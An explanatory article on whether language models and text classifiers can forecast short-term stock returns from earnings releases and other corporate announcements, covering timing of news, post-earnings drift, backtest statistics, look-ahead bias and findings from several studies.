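# Can language models predict short-term stock returns from corporate announcements?

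## What does it mean to predict a return from an announcement?

When a publicly traded company announces news about its business, its share price usually moves. Finance researchers have tried for decades to forecast these moves, at first from the reported numbers and later from the wording as well. Many now use large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn to continue a passage by training on enormous collections of text and can then answer questions about a new document. Usually, the researcher gives the model a press release or a headline and asks whether the news is good or bad for the company's shares. The researcher then converts the answer into a number, the *sentiment score* (for example +1, 0 or −1), and checks whether shares with high scores earned more than shares with low ones.

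The result depends heavily on which hours the return covers, so it helps to know when and where the news comes out.

### What companies announce, and where

In the United States, a company must report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, on Form 8-K. The SEC's bulletin *How to Read an 8-K* gives examples such as a bankruptcy, the loss of a major contract, the departure of a chief executive, and a change of auditor. Companies usually have four business days to file, and the public can find the forms on EDGAR, the SEC's online database.

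Quarterly earnings are the most closely watched of these announcements. The company typically sends a press release to a newswire, such as Business Wire or PR Newswire, which distributes it to news organisations and traders. It also files the release with an 8-K under Item 2.02, "Results of Operations and Financial Condition", almost always as Exhibit 99.1 and on the same day, according to edgar.tools' *Earnings 8-K lookup*. Managers often hold a conference call with analysts shortly afterwards. The full financial statements come later, in the quarterly report (Form 10-Q) or annual report (Form 10-K).

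A company can furnish an 8-K after it issues the press release. To use the SEC's limited exemption for earnings calls, it has until the call begins to furnish the form, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2023). The time on the filing can therefore be later than when traders first saw the news.

Most US companies announce earnings outside the regular trading session, which runs from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024), in *Warp Speed Price Moves*, cite several studies in which more than 95% of US firms did so. Wu, Akin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting the Structure of Press Releases for Predicting Earnings Announcement Returns*, found that 97% of the earnings releases they collected from 2005 to 2023 came out outside those hours. Trading continues in the evening and early morning, but with far fewer participants, and many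 databases of daily prices contain only the opening and closing prices of the regular session.

### One release, from publication to the next close

Suppose an invented company, Calder Pumps, reports its quarter on a Tuesday evening.

| Time | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 4:00 p.m. | The regular session closes | $50.00 |
| 4:05 p.m. | The press release goes out: earnings of $1.10 per share, against a forecast of $1.00 | |
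| Seconds later | The first after-hours trades take place | $53.50 |
| 4:20 p.m. | The 8-K appears on EDGAR | $53.80 |
| 5:00 p.m. | Managers hold the earnings call | $53.80 |
| Wednesday, 9:30 a.m. | The regular session opens | $54.00 |
| Wednesday, 4:00 p.m. | The regular session closes | $54.54 |

Calder earned ten cents per share more than analysts had expected. To compare such gaps across companies, researchers divide them by the share price:

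Earnings surprise = (reported earnings per share − analysts' consensus forecast) ÷ share price

Wu and colleagues take the median of the analysts' latest forecasts from the previous 90 days as the consensus and use the share price five trading days before the announcement. If Calder's shares also cost $50 on that day, its surprise is 0.10 ÷ 50, or 0.2%.

The shares rose 9.1% from Tuesday's close to Wednesday's close, but some of that rise may have nothing to do with Calder. The *abnormal return* is the part left after subtracting the return expected from the market's move. If the whole market rose 0.5% over the same hours, the abnormal return is about 8.6%. Some researchers subtract a closer benchmark, such as the return on a group of companies of similar size and valuation.

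The 9.1% has two parts, which differ in who could have earned them. The first is the *initial reaction*, the 8% gain from $50, the last price before the news, to $54, the first price after it. (Daily prices leave out Tuesday evening's trades, so a study that uses them treats Wednesday's opening price as the first one after the news.) To earn all of the initial reaction, a trader had to own the shares before the release came out. Some traders have done this illegally. Wu and colleagues recount how hackers stole thousands of unpublished earnings releases from newswires between roughly 2010 and 2015, and how the traders who bought the releases made more than $100 million.

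The shares then gained another 1%, rising from $54 to $54.54. This further movement in the same direction after the initial reaction is called *drift*. Someone who read the release before the market opened and bought at the open could have earned this 1%, minus trading costs.

Suppose a language model scores Calder's release +1. A researcher could compare that score with the 9.1%, the 8% or the 1%, and call a match with any of them predicting the return. A match with the initial reaction is evidence that the model interprets news much as investors do, which is useful for studying markets. But a trader can't act on it, because the price has already moved by the time anyone can feed the release to a model. Only a match with the drift is a forecast in the everyday sense.

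For overnight news, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, measure the initial reaction from the previous close to the next open, and the drift from that open to the same day's close. The gap between well-scored and badly scored shares was about nine times as large in the initial reaction as in the drift. Wu and colleagues measure the announcement-day return from close to close, which combines the two, and then run a separate test for a trader who buys or sells at 9:45 the next morning. Both choices are legitimate, but a result on "return prediction" is hard to interpret without knowing when the measured return begins.

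### Why there should be no drift, and why researchers found one anyway

In an efficient market, prices already reflect all public information. Christensen and colleagues write this as an equation in which the price today is the expected value of the share, given everything the public knows.

P = E[ v | public information ]

Here v is what the share is really worth and E means "the average expectation". If tomorrow's price will be the expected value given tomorrow's information, then today's best guess of tomorrow's price is today's price, so there is no predictable drift. Anything that could be foreseen from a published press release would already be in the price, and only fresh news can move it, in a direction nobody can forecast. (Investors do demand some reward for bearing risk, which adds a predictable return, but over a single day this is normally very small.) So a good release should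 make the price jump once, after which it is equally likely to rise or fall.

Christensen and colleagues studied after-hours trading in 50 heavily traded US stocks from 2008 to 2020 and found that the price jumped in more than 90% of the sessions with an earnings announcement, compared with 3.67% of those without one. A jump alone does not prove that the market is efficient, since it could be too small or too large. They therefore simulated a trader who bought or sold according to the earnings surprise and closed the position at 6:30 p.m. Trading at the first price after the release earned 1.80% on average. Paying the actual bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which one can sell and buy, reduced this to 0.72%, and a five-second delay reduced it to 0.41%. With longer delays, the profit was indistinguishable from chance. From 2016 onwards, even trading without delay earned no reliable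 profit after paying the spread. Timmermann told UC San Diego, in *Earnings News Cause Immediate Stock Price Jumps, Sometimes Moving Whole Market*, that it is too late by the time humans can react.

Older evidence, by contrast, linked earnings news to returns even after the announcement. In 1968 the accounting researchers Ray Ball and Philip Brown compared companies' annual earnings with their share prices. As expected, much of the news had reached prices before the report came out. But the earnings surprise was also related to returns for up to two months after the announcement, a result that troubled them, according to the textbook chapter *Ball and Brown (1968)*. Slides on their work at the Jacobs Levy Center (2019) call this the first reported "anomaly", a pattern that contradicts the theory of efficient markets. It later became known as post-earnings announcement drift. Victor Bernard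 and Jacob Thomas examined it more systematically in 1989 and found that buying the shares with the best earnings surprises and betting against those with the worst earned abnormal returns of 18% a year, according to a literature review by Fink (2020).

Trading costs may explain why traders don't capture these profits. In *Liquidity and Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift*, Chordia, Goyal and colleagues found that the strategy returned 0.04% a month among the shares that are easiest to trade and 2.43% among the hardest, where trading is expensive. They estimated that costs would take 70% to 100% of the strategy's profits before costs. Other researchers attribute the drift to limited attention and suggest that investors with many announcements to read take a while to get through them.

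The drift has also shrunk. In *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift*, Martineau ranked US earnings surprises from 1984 to 2019 into ten groups. In the late 1980s, moving up one group added about 0.2 percentage points to a larger company's return around the announcement and another 0.3 points over the following 60 trading days. By 2016–2019, the announcement effect was 1.2 points and there was no later gain. The drift disappeared around 2006 for larger companies and about ten years later for microcaps, which are companies small enough to rank in the bottom fifth of the New York Stock Exchange by market value.

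Two papers accepted for publication in 2025 report that the drift still exists, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Post-Earnings Announcement Drift a Thing?* The finance professor Avanidhar Subrahmanyam replied that microcaps, which make up about 3% of the market's value, account for much of the disagreement. When he rebuilt one of the drift strategies on data from 2001 to 2024, it narrowly passed the usual test of statistical significance with microcaps included and failed without them.

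Given this history, a large drift among big, heavily traded companies would be surprising today, and a researcher who finds one should first look for a mistake in the test. But Martineau's result concerns only the earnings surprise, a single number that a computer can extract instantly. Investors may be slower to absorb an announcement's wording, or announcements that contain no such number, which leaves some room for a language model that interprets text well.

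### How researchers measure a forecast

Researchers test a forecast with a *backtest*, a simulation of how a trading rule would have performed in the past. The most common rule is a *long-short portfolio*. Each day the simulated trader buys the shares with good scores and sells short the shares with bad ones. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later, hopefully at a lower price. If the good-score shares rise 0.6% and the bad-score shares fall 0.2%, the portfolio earns 0.8%. Because the trader bets in both directions, market-wide rises and falls largely cancel out.

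Daily profits like this are small, so researchers measure them in *basis points* (bp), or hundredths of a percentage point. The 0.8% above is 80 bp.

*Rank correlation* measures the same skill without a portfolio. The researcher ranks the shares by score and by return, then measures how well the two rankings agree. The result runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to +1 (identical). If a model ranks five shares correctly except that it swaps first with second and fourth with fifth, the rank correlation is 0.8. Real forecasts of daily returns score far lower, since most of what moves a share on a given day is unrelated to the text.

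Judging a strategy's average profit also requires knowing how much the profit varies. The *Sharpe ratio* divides the average excess return (the return above what a safe investment pays) by its standard deviation, which measures the typical size of its fluctuations. A long-short portfolio in principle needs no money of its own, so researchers usually use its return without subtracting the safe return. A strategy that earns an average of 10 bp a day with a standard deviation of 100 bp has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.1. Multiplying by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, gives an annual ratio of about 1.6.

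How long must such a record be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation? The standard yardstick is the *t-statistic*, the average return divided by the uncertainty in that average, and by convention a value of 2 or more counts as statistically significant. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, show how it is linked to the Sharpe ratio. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so, if returns on different days are independent of one another:

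t-statistic ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √(years observed)

A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which many investors would be glad to have, needs about four years of data to reach t = 2. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 needs one year, and six months is enough only if the Sharpe ratio is 2.8 or higher.

Even a t-statistic of 2 can mislead if the researcher tried many strategies and reported the best. Harvey and Liu calculate that a result with a 5% chance of arising by luck in one test has a 40% chance of turning up at least once in ten independent tests. In another of their examples, a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over twenty years, which looks solid on its own (t is about 3.4). If it was the best of 200 attempts, adjusting for those attempts lowers the Sharpe ratio to 0.32. Anyone testing language models can easily make many attempts without noticing, because each combination of model,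 prompt and holding period counts as another attempt.

### Two sources of false accuracy

*Look-ahead bias* occurs when a simulated trader has information that a real one could not have had. Careful statistics do not correct it, but researchers who work with financial data have long taken precautions against it. Wu and colleagues, for instance, fit their forecasting formula on one year's releases and apply it only to the next year's.

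Another difficulty with language models is that their training text may cover the test period. Each model has a *training cutoff*, the date its training text ends. To avoid an overlap, Lopez-Lira and Tang used a version of GPT-4 with a September 2021 cutoff and began their test in October 2021.

Two kinds of look-ahead bias matter most for the studies that follow. A *timing error* occurs when a researcher matches a text to the wrong price window. For example, a researcher might treat Calder's Tuesday evening release as Wednesday's news and let the simulated trader buy at Tuesday's close, before the release came out. *Training memory* occurs when the model's training text already contained the outcome, such as an article on how Calder's shares soared, so the score reflects what happened rather than what the release implied.

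## How does a language model score an announcement?

Every test of this kind begins by scoring the announcements. The scoring methods differ mainly in where their standard for good and bad news comes from. The standard can come from a list of words, sentences that people labelled by hand, the returns that followed past announcements, or the general text a large model was trained on.

| Method | Input | Output | Needs past returns? |
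|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Counts of listed words | Balance of positive and negative words | No |
| FinBERT-type classifier | A sentence or short passage | Probabilities of positive, neutral and negative | No, but needs hand-labelled sentences |
| Text embedding plus regression | The text as a list of numbers | Predicted return, or chance of a rise | Yes |
| General model asked in plain words | The text and an instruction | "Good", "bad" or "unknown", often with a number | No |
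| Event extraction | The text and a list of event types | A label such as "guidance cut" | Only to turn the label into a forecast |

### Word lists and classifiers

The simplest program counts words from a positive and a negative list. A common formula is

Score = (positive words − negative words) ÷ (positive words + negative words)

If Calder's release contains 12 positive words and 4 negative ones, it scores (12 − 4) ÷ (12 + 4), or 0.5. Everyday word lists do badly on financial text because they count words like "liability" as negative, even though it is an ordinary technical term in accounting. In 2011, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published word lists made for company filings in their paper *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*

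Counting words also ignores their order. *Sentence-Level Sentiment Analysis of Financial News* (Lutz, Pröllochs and Neumann, 2019) gives the example of a company that reduced its costs and increased its profit margin. Swapping "costs" and "profit margin" would turn this into bad news without changing how often each word appears.

FinBERT, which Dogu Araci released in 2019, takes context into account. Araci took BERT, a general language model from Google, and *fine-tuned* it (trained it further on a narrow task) using the Financial PhraseBank, a collection of sentences from financial news that people with financial expertise had labelled positive, neutral or negative. For each passage, FinBERT outputs a probability for each label. Researchers usually subtract the negative probability from the positive one, so a passage rated 0.80 positive, 0.15 neutral and 0.05 negative scores 0.75.

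FinBERT accepts at most 512 *tokens*, the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text. An earnings release with its financial tables is usually much longer, so the researcher has to shorten it or score it in pieces and average the scores.

A tone classifier can also mistake bad news for good news. In *Beyond Sentiment*, Zhu, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran FinBERT on a headline in which the US aviation regulator urged airlines to act as wireless carriers planned a 5G "signal boost". FinBERT rated this regulatory warning strongly positive (0.94), probably because of words like "boost", but the associated share fell. On 41,618 pairs of articles and shares, FinBERT and the general model Llama 3.1 disagreed about the tone 53.5% of the time, though this doesn't show which model was right. The rate was 39% for merger news, which uses fairly standard language, and 67% for articles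 that fitted no event category.

### Learning the score from past returns

An *embedding* is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred or more, that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An embedding does not itself indicate whether news is good or bad for a stock, so the researcher fits a regression on the embeddings of past announcements and the returns that followed them. The regression finds a weight for each number in the list so that the weighted sums best match those returns. Applying the same weights to a new announcement's embedding gives its predicted return, which is its score.

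Lutz and colleagues did an early version of this with *ad hoc announcements*, the notices that German companies must publish when they have news that could move their share price. After filtering, they had 6,258 English-language announcements from 2001 to 2017, containing 91,315 sentences. They wanted a score for each sentence, but the market reacts to the whole announcement. Their solution was to turn each sentence *i* into an embedding xᵢ, convert it into a chance yᵢ between 0 and 1 that the sentence is positive, and choose the weights that minimise

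(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ S(xᵢ, xⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)² + (λ/K) Σₖ (average y in announcement k − lₖ)²

N is the number of sentences, K is the number of announcements, and S is the similarity between two sentences. The label lₖ is 1 if announcement k had a positive abnormal return and 0 if negative. The first term grows when similar sentences get different scores. The second grows when an announcement's average sentence score differs from its label, and λ sets the weight of this second term.

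The method was right on up to 69.9% of sentences that people had labelled, at least 3.8 percentage points better than the alternatives. For predicting the direction of the price move after whole announcements, the best accuracy was 64.4%, measured on the data used for fitting. Always guessing a rise would have been right for about 56% of the announcements.

Researchers often used German announcements because companies had to publish them promptly through standard channels. In *News-based trading strategies*, Feuerriegel and Prendinger (2018) used announcements from 2004 to mid-2011 to simulate a trader who bought after very positive announcements and sold short after very negative ones. They compared the average returns that different cut-offs would have earned and chose cut-offs at around the most extreme 10% of scores. Harvey and Liu warn about this kind of search. Feuerriegel and Prendinger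 explain that the trader profits if the order goes in shortly before the price adjusts, so their rule was meant to catch the initial reaction, not the drift.

Any method that learns from returns depends on the period over which the researcher measures them. Lutz and colleagues used the abnormal return on the announcement day, so their model learned which sentences go with a price jump. A researcher who wants to forecast drift has to fit the model to returns that begin after the jump, which are smaller and noisier.

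### Asking a general model

A large language model can score an announcement without any fitting, using only an instruction and the text. Lopez-Lira and Tang, for example, asked about one headline and one horizon and got back a yes, a no or an "unknown". In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) told each model that it was a financial expert, gave it a headline and a company name, and asked how the news could affect the share price over the next day, week and month. For each horizon, the model had to answer GOOD, BAD or UNKNOWN, add a score from 0 (strongly negative) to 100 (strongly positive), and give a reason in under 30 words. To make the answers repeatable, the researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero.

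The researcher supplies no returns, but because of training memory the score may still reflect them.

### Extracting the event

All of these methods except the regression mainly measure tone, and a company's tone is partly habit. *LLM-Enhanced Dynamic Financial Knowledge Graphs for Cross-Entity Signal Propagation and alpha discovery* (2026) points out that a company that is always optimistic gets a positive score every quarter, but only the unexpected part of its news moves the price. One remedy is to ask the model what happened. If Calder lowers its guidance (management's own forecast of future results), the label "guidance cut" applies even if the chief executive's letter is cheerful.

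In *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy*, Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues (2026), who work at a data company, wrote definitions for 119 event types. They then had a small language model tag 292,984 Form 8-K filings from January 2022 to June 2026 with the types that applied to each. The SEC's own item codes are coarse. Item 5.02, for instance, covers both a chief executive's exit and a single director's routine retirement.

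The model had to support each tag with a quotation. A program split the quotation into overlapping runs of four words and rejected it unless at least 40% of the runs appeared in the filing. Then a second model, given only the quotation and the definition of the event type, graded the match from 1 to 5. To check the grades, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge 5,125 of the tags against the full filings. It judged 12% of grade 1 tags and 96% of grade 5 tags correct. About 73% of all tags were correct, and keeping only grades 4 and 5 raised this to 93% but discarded almost half of the tags. When the first model graded its own tags as it wrote them, it gave about three quarters of them the top grade, which made the grades much less useful as a filter.

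The labels separate events that tend to move share prices a lot from those that move them less. Dolphin and colleagues measured how far each share moved relative to its normal daily variation, on a scale where a filing without news averages about 1.0. Clinical trial results averaged 2.75 and earnings releases about 2.7. Within Item 5.02, the departure of a chief executive averaged 1.32 and the appointment of an officer 1.06. But they measured only the size of the moves. Shares can rise or fall when a chief executive leaves, so a forecast also requires a judgement about direction.

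One way to get that judgement is to train on returns again. In *Structured Event Representation and Stock Return Predictability*, Li, Qiao and Zheng (2025) had a language model reduce newspaper articles to triplets of subject, action and object, such as "Calder, cuts, guidance". It also linked each name to an entry in an online database, so that "Donald Trump" and "President Trump" counted as the same person. They then trained a second model to predict returns from the triplets and from information about each company, because the same event can affect companies differently. In their example, Trump's election may be good for oil companies and bad for clean-energy ones. On later data, trading on the daily forecasts earned 10.9% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.78, well ahead of the tone scores and embeddings they tested for comparison.

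Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for news-data or trading companies, combined event labels with tone in *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*. They sorted 4.57 million articles on US shares from 2023 to 2026 into 17 event types and measured how far the share price moved in the direction of each article's tone. On earnings news, shares moved 1.41% in that direction over the six trading days ending on publication day, and very little in the following week. Some of the early move is an artefact, since journalists often write about a share because it has already moved. There was no such run-up before companies' own releases on press wires.

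From the sixth to the twentieth trading day after earnings news, shares moved another 0.22% in the direction of the news's tone, compared with similar shares that had neutral coverage. After product launches, they reversed by 0.18%. So a positive tone can precede a further rise or a reversal, depending on the event. The earnings figure halves to 0.11% when only the first report of each story counts, and Kargarzadeh and colleagues call the gain small relative to likely trading costs.

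### Does reading tone better mean forecasting better?

In *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, Bisharat and Hean (2026) measured how well twelve scoring methods reproduced human labels, then checked whether the scores were associated with earnings surprises and returns. They added Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial Anthropic model that newer models have since overtaken, as an extra comparison.

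For the first part they used the 2,264 PhraseBank sentences on which all the human labellers agreed.

| Model | Type | Sentences labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | Word list | 54.3% |
| VADER | Word list | 57.1% |
| Loughran-McDonald | Word list for finance | 64.3% |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | General model | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | General model | 82.3% |
| Mistral (7B) | General model | 88.7% |
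| FinBERT-Tone | Financial classifier | 91.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | General model | 92.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General model | 93.6% |
| FinBERT | Financial classifier | 97.2% |
| FinancialBERT | Financial classifier | 98.9% |
| DistilRoBERTa-Financial | Financial classifier | 99.7% |
| RoBERTa-Large-Financial | Financial classifier | 99.9% |

About 61% of these sentences are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have beaten two of the three word lists. The top scores are also misleading, because at least three of the top four models had already seen some of the test sentences with their answers. Bisharat and Hean point out that the developers of the two best models had fine-tuned them on PhraseBank, and Zhu and colleagues say the same of FinBERT. The fairer comparison is between FinBERT-Tone and the general models. Qwen, a small model that anyone can download, did as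 well as FinBERT-Tone, and its score was not significantly different from Claude's.

Sentences that all labellers agreed on are also easier for models to classify. *Can News Predict the Market?* (Karaoglu and Gowda, 2026) tested similar models on all 4,846 PhraseBank sentences, including those where only half of the labellers agreed. FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97% to 89%, and a larger Llama model's fell from 92% to 80%.

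For the second part, Bisharat and Hean collected 221 quarterly earnings releases that 15 large US companies filed with the SEC between 2022 and mid-2026. They had each model score every release, then computed the rank correlation of the scores with the earnings surprise and with the next-day return, measured from the close on the announcement day to the close on the next trading day.

Several of the financial classifiers' scores rose with the earnings surprise, FinancialBERT's most strongly. Scores from Mistral, Llama and Claude also rose with it, though the estimates for Mistral and Llama were less precise. Scores tracked the surprise best for the largest beats and misses, and much less closely when earnings were near the forecast. None of the thirteen models' scores had a statistically significant correlation with next-day returns. These correlations were mostly positive but small, and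 the models that did best on PhraseBank did no better at predicting returns.

The sample is too small for this null result to rule out a useful forecast. With 221 releases, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 1 ÷ √220, or 0.067, so an estimate has to exceed about 0.13 to differ significantly from zero. A model whose true correlation was exactly 0.13 would produce an estimate that large only half the time. Useful forecasts of daily returns have much lower correlations. When Cheng and colleagues averaged the ratings of several models on a far larger set of headlines, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a next-day return about 0.13 percentage points higher. The returns had a standard deviation of about 6%, so this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.02. An estimate of that size would need some 8,000 releases to reach significance.

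A second problem is that the return window starts at the close on the announcement day for every company, but companies publish at different times. Bisharat and Hean do not list the release times, but eight of the 15 companies usually report after the close (Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Intel, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Tesla). The other seven usually report before the open (JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Johnson & Johnson, ExxonMobil, Walmart, Procter & Gamble and Coca-Cola).

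For a company like Apple, the window includes the initial reaction. If Coca-Cola reports at 7 a.m. on a Tuesday, the window runs from Tuesday's close to Wednesday's close, so it starts after investors have had a full trading day to respond. If the companies kept to their usual reporting times and contributed equal numbers of returns, about 118 of the 221 returns include the initial reaction and about 103 do not. The most extreme returns, −26.1% and +24.4%, look much more like first reactions to earnings than ordinary second-day returns.

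The study pools two different tests: whether tone matches the initial reaction in one group, and whether it predicts the second day's return in the other. In either group alone, a correlation would have to be about 0.18 or 0.19 to be significant. Bisharat and Hean also report that earnings surprises were only modestly related to next-day returns in their data. Earnings surprises are known to move prices, so a test that barely detects them can't rule out a weaker signal.

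The scores may also have varied too little to rank the releases well. All twelve methods in the main comparison gave positive scores on average. On a scale from −1 to +1, FinancialBERT's mean was 0.82 and Gemma's was 0.79. High scores are to be expected because companies write their own press releases. These models received the analysts' forecast only if the release mentioned it. Otherwise, the text reporting Calder's $1.10 per share would be the same whether analysts expected $1.00 or $1.20.

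Karaoglu and Gowda found the same gap between tone and returns with news articles. They built 480 test cases from 20 US companies, with forecast periods of 1 to 31 days starting between April 2025 and January 2026, and held back 192 cases from eight companies for the final test. Five models had to predict whether the share would rise, fall or stay within its normal range. Always answering "normal range" would have been right in 48.4% of cases, while the models were right in 30% to 38%. The model that was worst at labelling PhraseBank sentences, with 67% accuracy, had the best balance across the three outcomes. Each of the other four correctly predicted only one of the 38 falls.

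A model loses accuracy on this benchmark whenever it predicts a move and the share price stays flat, so it can score poorly even if it ranks the shares slightly better than chance. The result is also fragile because the test covers only eight companies. Still, it doesn't support choosing a model by its PhraseBank score.

Zhu and colleagues report a clear forecasting gain, with 62% accuracy on next-day direction when they combined FinBERT's scores with event labels and other details from Llama. But they sampled their articles at random with replacement before splitting them into training and test sets, so copies of the same article could end up in both. With this method, about 55% of the test articles would be expected to appear in the training set too, and a flexible model can memorise their outcomes.

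### How often models disagree, and what follows

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a headline's tone score depends on which company's model produces it. They used 133,867 headlines about 3,895 US shares from 2023 and 2024, and models from OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral.

For the next day, all six models gave the same label to at least half of the headlines, but on at least a quarter they disagreed as much as if they had split evenly between GOOD and UNKNOWN. On the 0–100 scale, the standard deviation across the models averaged 8.4 points for the next day, 14.6 for the next week and 8.3 for the next month. The models disagreed more about news released overnight, when most earnings releases come out.

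One headline reported that the cinema chain AMC was selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture and moving to a licensing partnership. Four models rated this good for the stock over the next day, with scores of 70 or 75, citing the cash or the change of strategy. OpenAI's and Google's models rated it bad, at 40 and 35, because AMC was giving up a business. When the forecast period was the next month, those two rated it good, Mistral's rated it bad and the other three gave "unknown".

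Cheng and colleagues argue that such splits reflect different reasoning, not random noise. They extracted the cause and effect from the models' explanations and found that pairs of models with the same label gave more similar causes (0.39 on a similarity scale where 1 is identical) than pairs with different labels (0.30). But Li and colleagues object to this kind of evidence in general, because a model may produce an explanation to fit an answer it has already given. In that case, the explanations would differ whenever the labels did, even if the split were random.

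Disagreement between models had no significant relation to the next day's return on its own, but it did predict returns after that. A one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement went with returns 0.12 percentage points lower over the rest of the week and 0.33 points lower over the rest of the month. The researchers explain this with the economist Edward Miller's 1977 argument that when investors disagree and short selling is difficult, optimists set the price, which later falls back. Trading volume was also higher after headlines the models disagreed on, but only by about 5% of a standard deviation on the next day.

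Cheng and colleagues found that the link between models' disagreement about news and returns over the rest of the week was 67% weaker for news that came out while ChatGPT was down. This suggests that some investors were trading on what the chatbots told them. Ambiguous news may contribute to the link, since models may disagree about it and human investors also find it hard to value, but ambiguity alone would not easily explain the drop during outages.

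The main results also held for 2024 alone, which the six models' training text did not cover because it ended before November 2023. Memory of outcomes should affect disagreement between models less than it affects a forecast, because models that had all read about the outcome would tend to agree.

Among companies below the median market value on the New York Stock Exchange, the price drift in the 30 to 40 trading days after an earnings announcement was stronger when the models' ratings varied more between the day, week and month horizons. Among larger companies, this disagreement went with a weaker price reaction on the announcement day and made no difference to the drift afterwards. Cheng and colleagues found some drift among the larger companies in 2023 and 2024, which is surprising because Martineau found that it had disappeared there by about 2006.

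## How much of the announcement-day price move does the text explain?

Earnings releases suit this question well because the earnings surprise, which any trader can compute, is another possible explanation for the price move. The useful test is how much the text explains beyond the surprise. Wu and colleagues ran this test on 134,354 US earnings releases from 2006 to 2023.

### From press release to predicted return

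Wu and colleagues collected releases that companies had attached to their 8-K filings. They deleted the financial tables, contact details and standard legal warnings, which left mostly the managers' prose. The remaining text still included some of the numbers, in sentences such as "revenue rose 12%".

They then turned each release into a list of numbers in five ways. Two methods measure how much of a release belongs to each of a set of topics. One uses 180 topics that other researchers had extracted from *Wall Street Journal* articles, and the other uses 50 that Wu and colleagues extracted from the releases themselves. The remaining three methods use 768-number embeddings from BERT, FinBERT and MPNET, a general model in the same family as BERT. Each embedding covers only the first 512 tokens, which is roughly the first fifth of an average release of about 10,000 characters.

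To turn the lists into predicted returns, Wu and colleagues used a Lasso regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

(1/2N) Σᵢ (rᵢ − xᵢ·w)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here rᵢ is the return for release i, xᵢ is the release's list of numbers, and N is the number of releases. The first term measures the prediction errors. The second grows with the size of the weights, so the regression sets a weight to zero unless it reduces the first term by more than it adds to the second. Without this penalty, a regression with 768 weights and only 5,000 to 10,000 releases a year would fit a lot of noise.

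Each year's releases supplied the weights for scoring the next year's, starting with 2005. The predicted return is the release's text score. Finally, Wu and colleagues fitted one more formula across all the years:

Announcement-day return = a + b × earnings surprise + c × text score

For Calder, the announcement-day return would be the whole 9.1%.

### What the wording adds

The usual measure of such a formula is *R²*, the share of the variation in returns that the formula explains. Guessing the average return every time gives an R² of 0%, and a perfect formula has an R² of 100%.

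The earnings surprise alone had an R² of 3.3%. Adding FinBERT's text score raised it to 4.4%. With BERT it rose to 4.0%, with MPNET to 3.5% and with the newspaper topics to 3.4%, while the topics from the releases left it at 3.3%. Adding all five text scores together gave 4.4%, the same as adding FinBERT's alone.

An R² of 4.4% is low. It means that knowing both the surprise and the text shrinks the typical forecasting error by only about 2%. The average returns look far more impressive. Wu and colleagues sorted the releases into fifths by earnings surprise and into fifths by text score, using the average of the five methods. These are the average announcement-day returns for the two extreme groups of surprises:

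| Earnings surprise | Lowest text scores | Second fifth | Middle fifth | Fourth fifth | Highest text scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 1.57% | 3.00% | 4.35% | 4.12% | 4.58% |
| Lowest fifth | −5.06% | −3.87% | −3.50% | −2.91% | −2.40% |

The best and worst corners differ by almost ten percentage points. Both results can be true because each cell averages thousands of releases, while individual shares scatter widely around that average. A company in the top right corner can easily fall 5% on the day.

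The text seems to add information beyond the earnings surprise, but less than the surprise itself contributes. In the table, moving from the lowest to the highest text scores adds about 3 points to the return, while moving from the lowest to the highest surprises adds between 6.6 and 7.9 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that the two are equally informative, based on SHAP values, which divide each prediction among its inputs. Averaging the size of each input's contribution, they attribute 52% to FinBERT's text score and 48% to the surprise. The two results probably differ because most earnings surprises are tiny and a few are very large. An average over all releases gives little weight to the large surprises, although they account for many of the biggest price moves.

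The text score partly reflects how managers assign credit and blame. Wu and colleagues identified the words that raised or lowered FinBERT's predictions most, then had GPT-4o sort them by topic. Words about the company's own financial performance made up 16% of the words that raised predictions and 7% of those that lowered them. For words about markets and the economy, the shares were 5% and 8%. This fits the self-serving bias, in which people credit themselves for success and blame circumstances for failure. The pattern is tentative, though, because GPT-4o could sort only about a fifth of the words.

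### Would a model without hindsight do as well?

Refitting the weights each year keeps future returns out of the regression, but it doesn't keep later information out of the language models. Wu and colleagues limited this problem by choosing models built before 2020, which protects the test for 2020–2023 but not for the first fourteen of its eighteen years. FinBERT dates from 2019, so when it scores a release from 2006, its training text may reflect what later happened to the company or its industry. The newspaper topics have the same flaw, since they include words like "iphone" that meant nothing in 2005. The topic model built on the releases themselves was the only method that learned solely from earlier releases, and it added nothing to the R². That may only mean that topics are a crude summary, but the measured gain from text still comes from methods that could have used later information.

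Two other studies address this weakness. Siano (2025), in *The News in Earnings Announcement Disclosures*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, to predict returns from press releases. The predictions alone explained 14.9% of the variation in returns (adjusted R²). To check for hindsight, Siano fine-tuned the model on releases from 2006–2013 and tested it on 27,853 releases from 2021–2023, after the model's general training text ended in July 2019. The R² was 14.3%, so hindsight can't explain much of the result.

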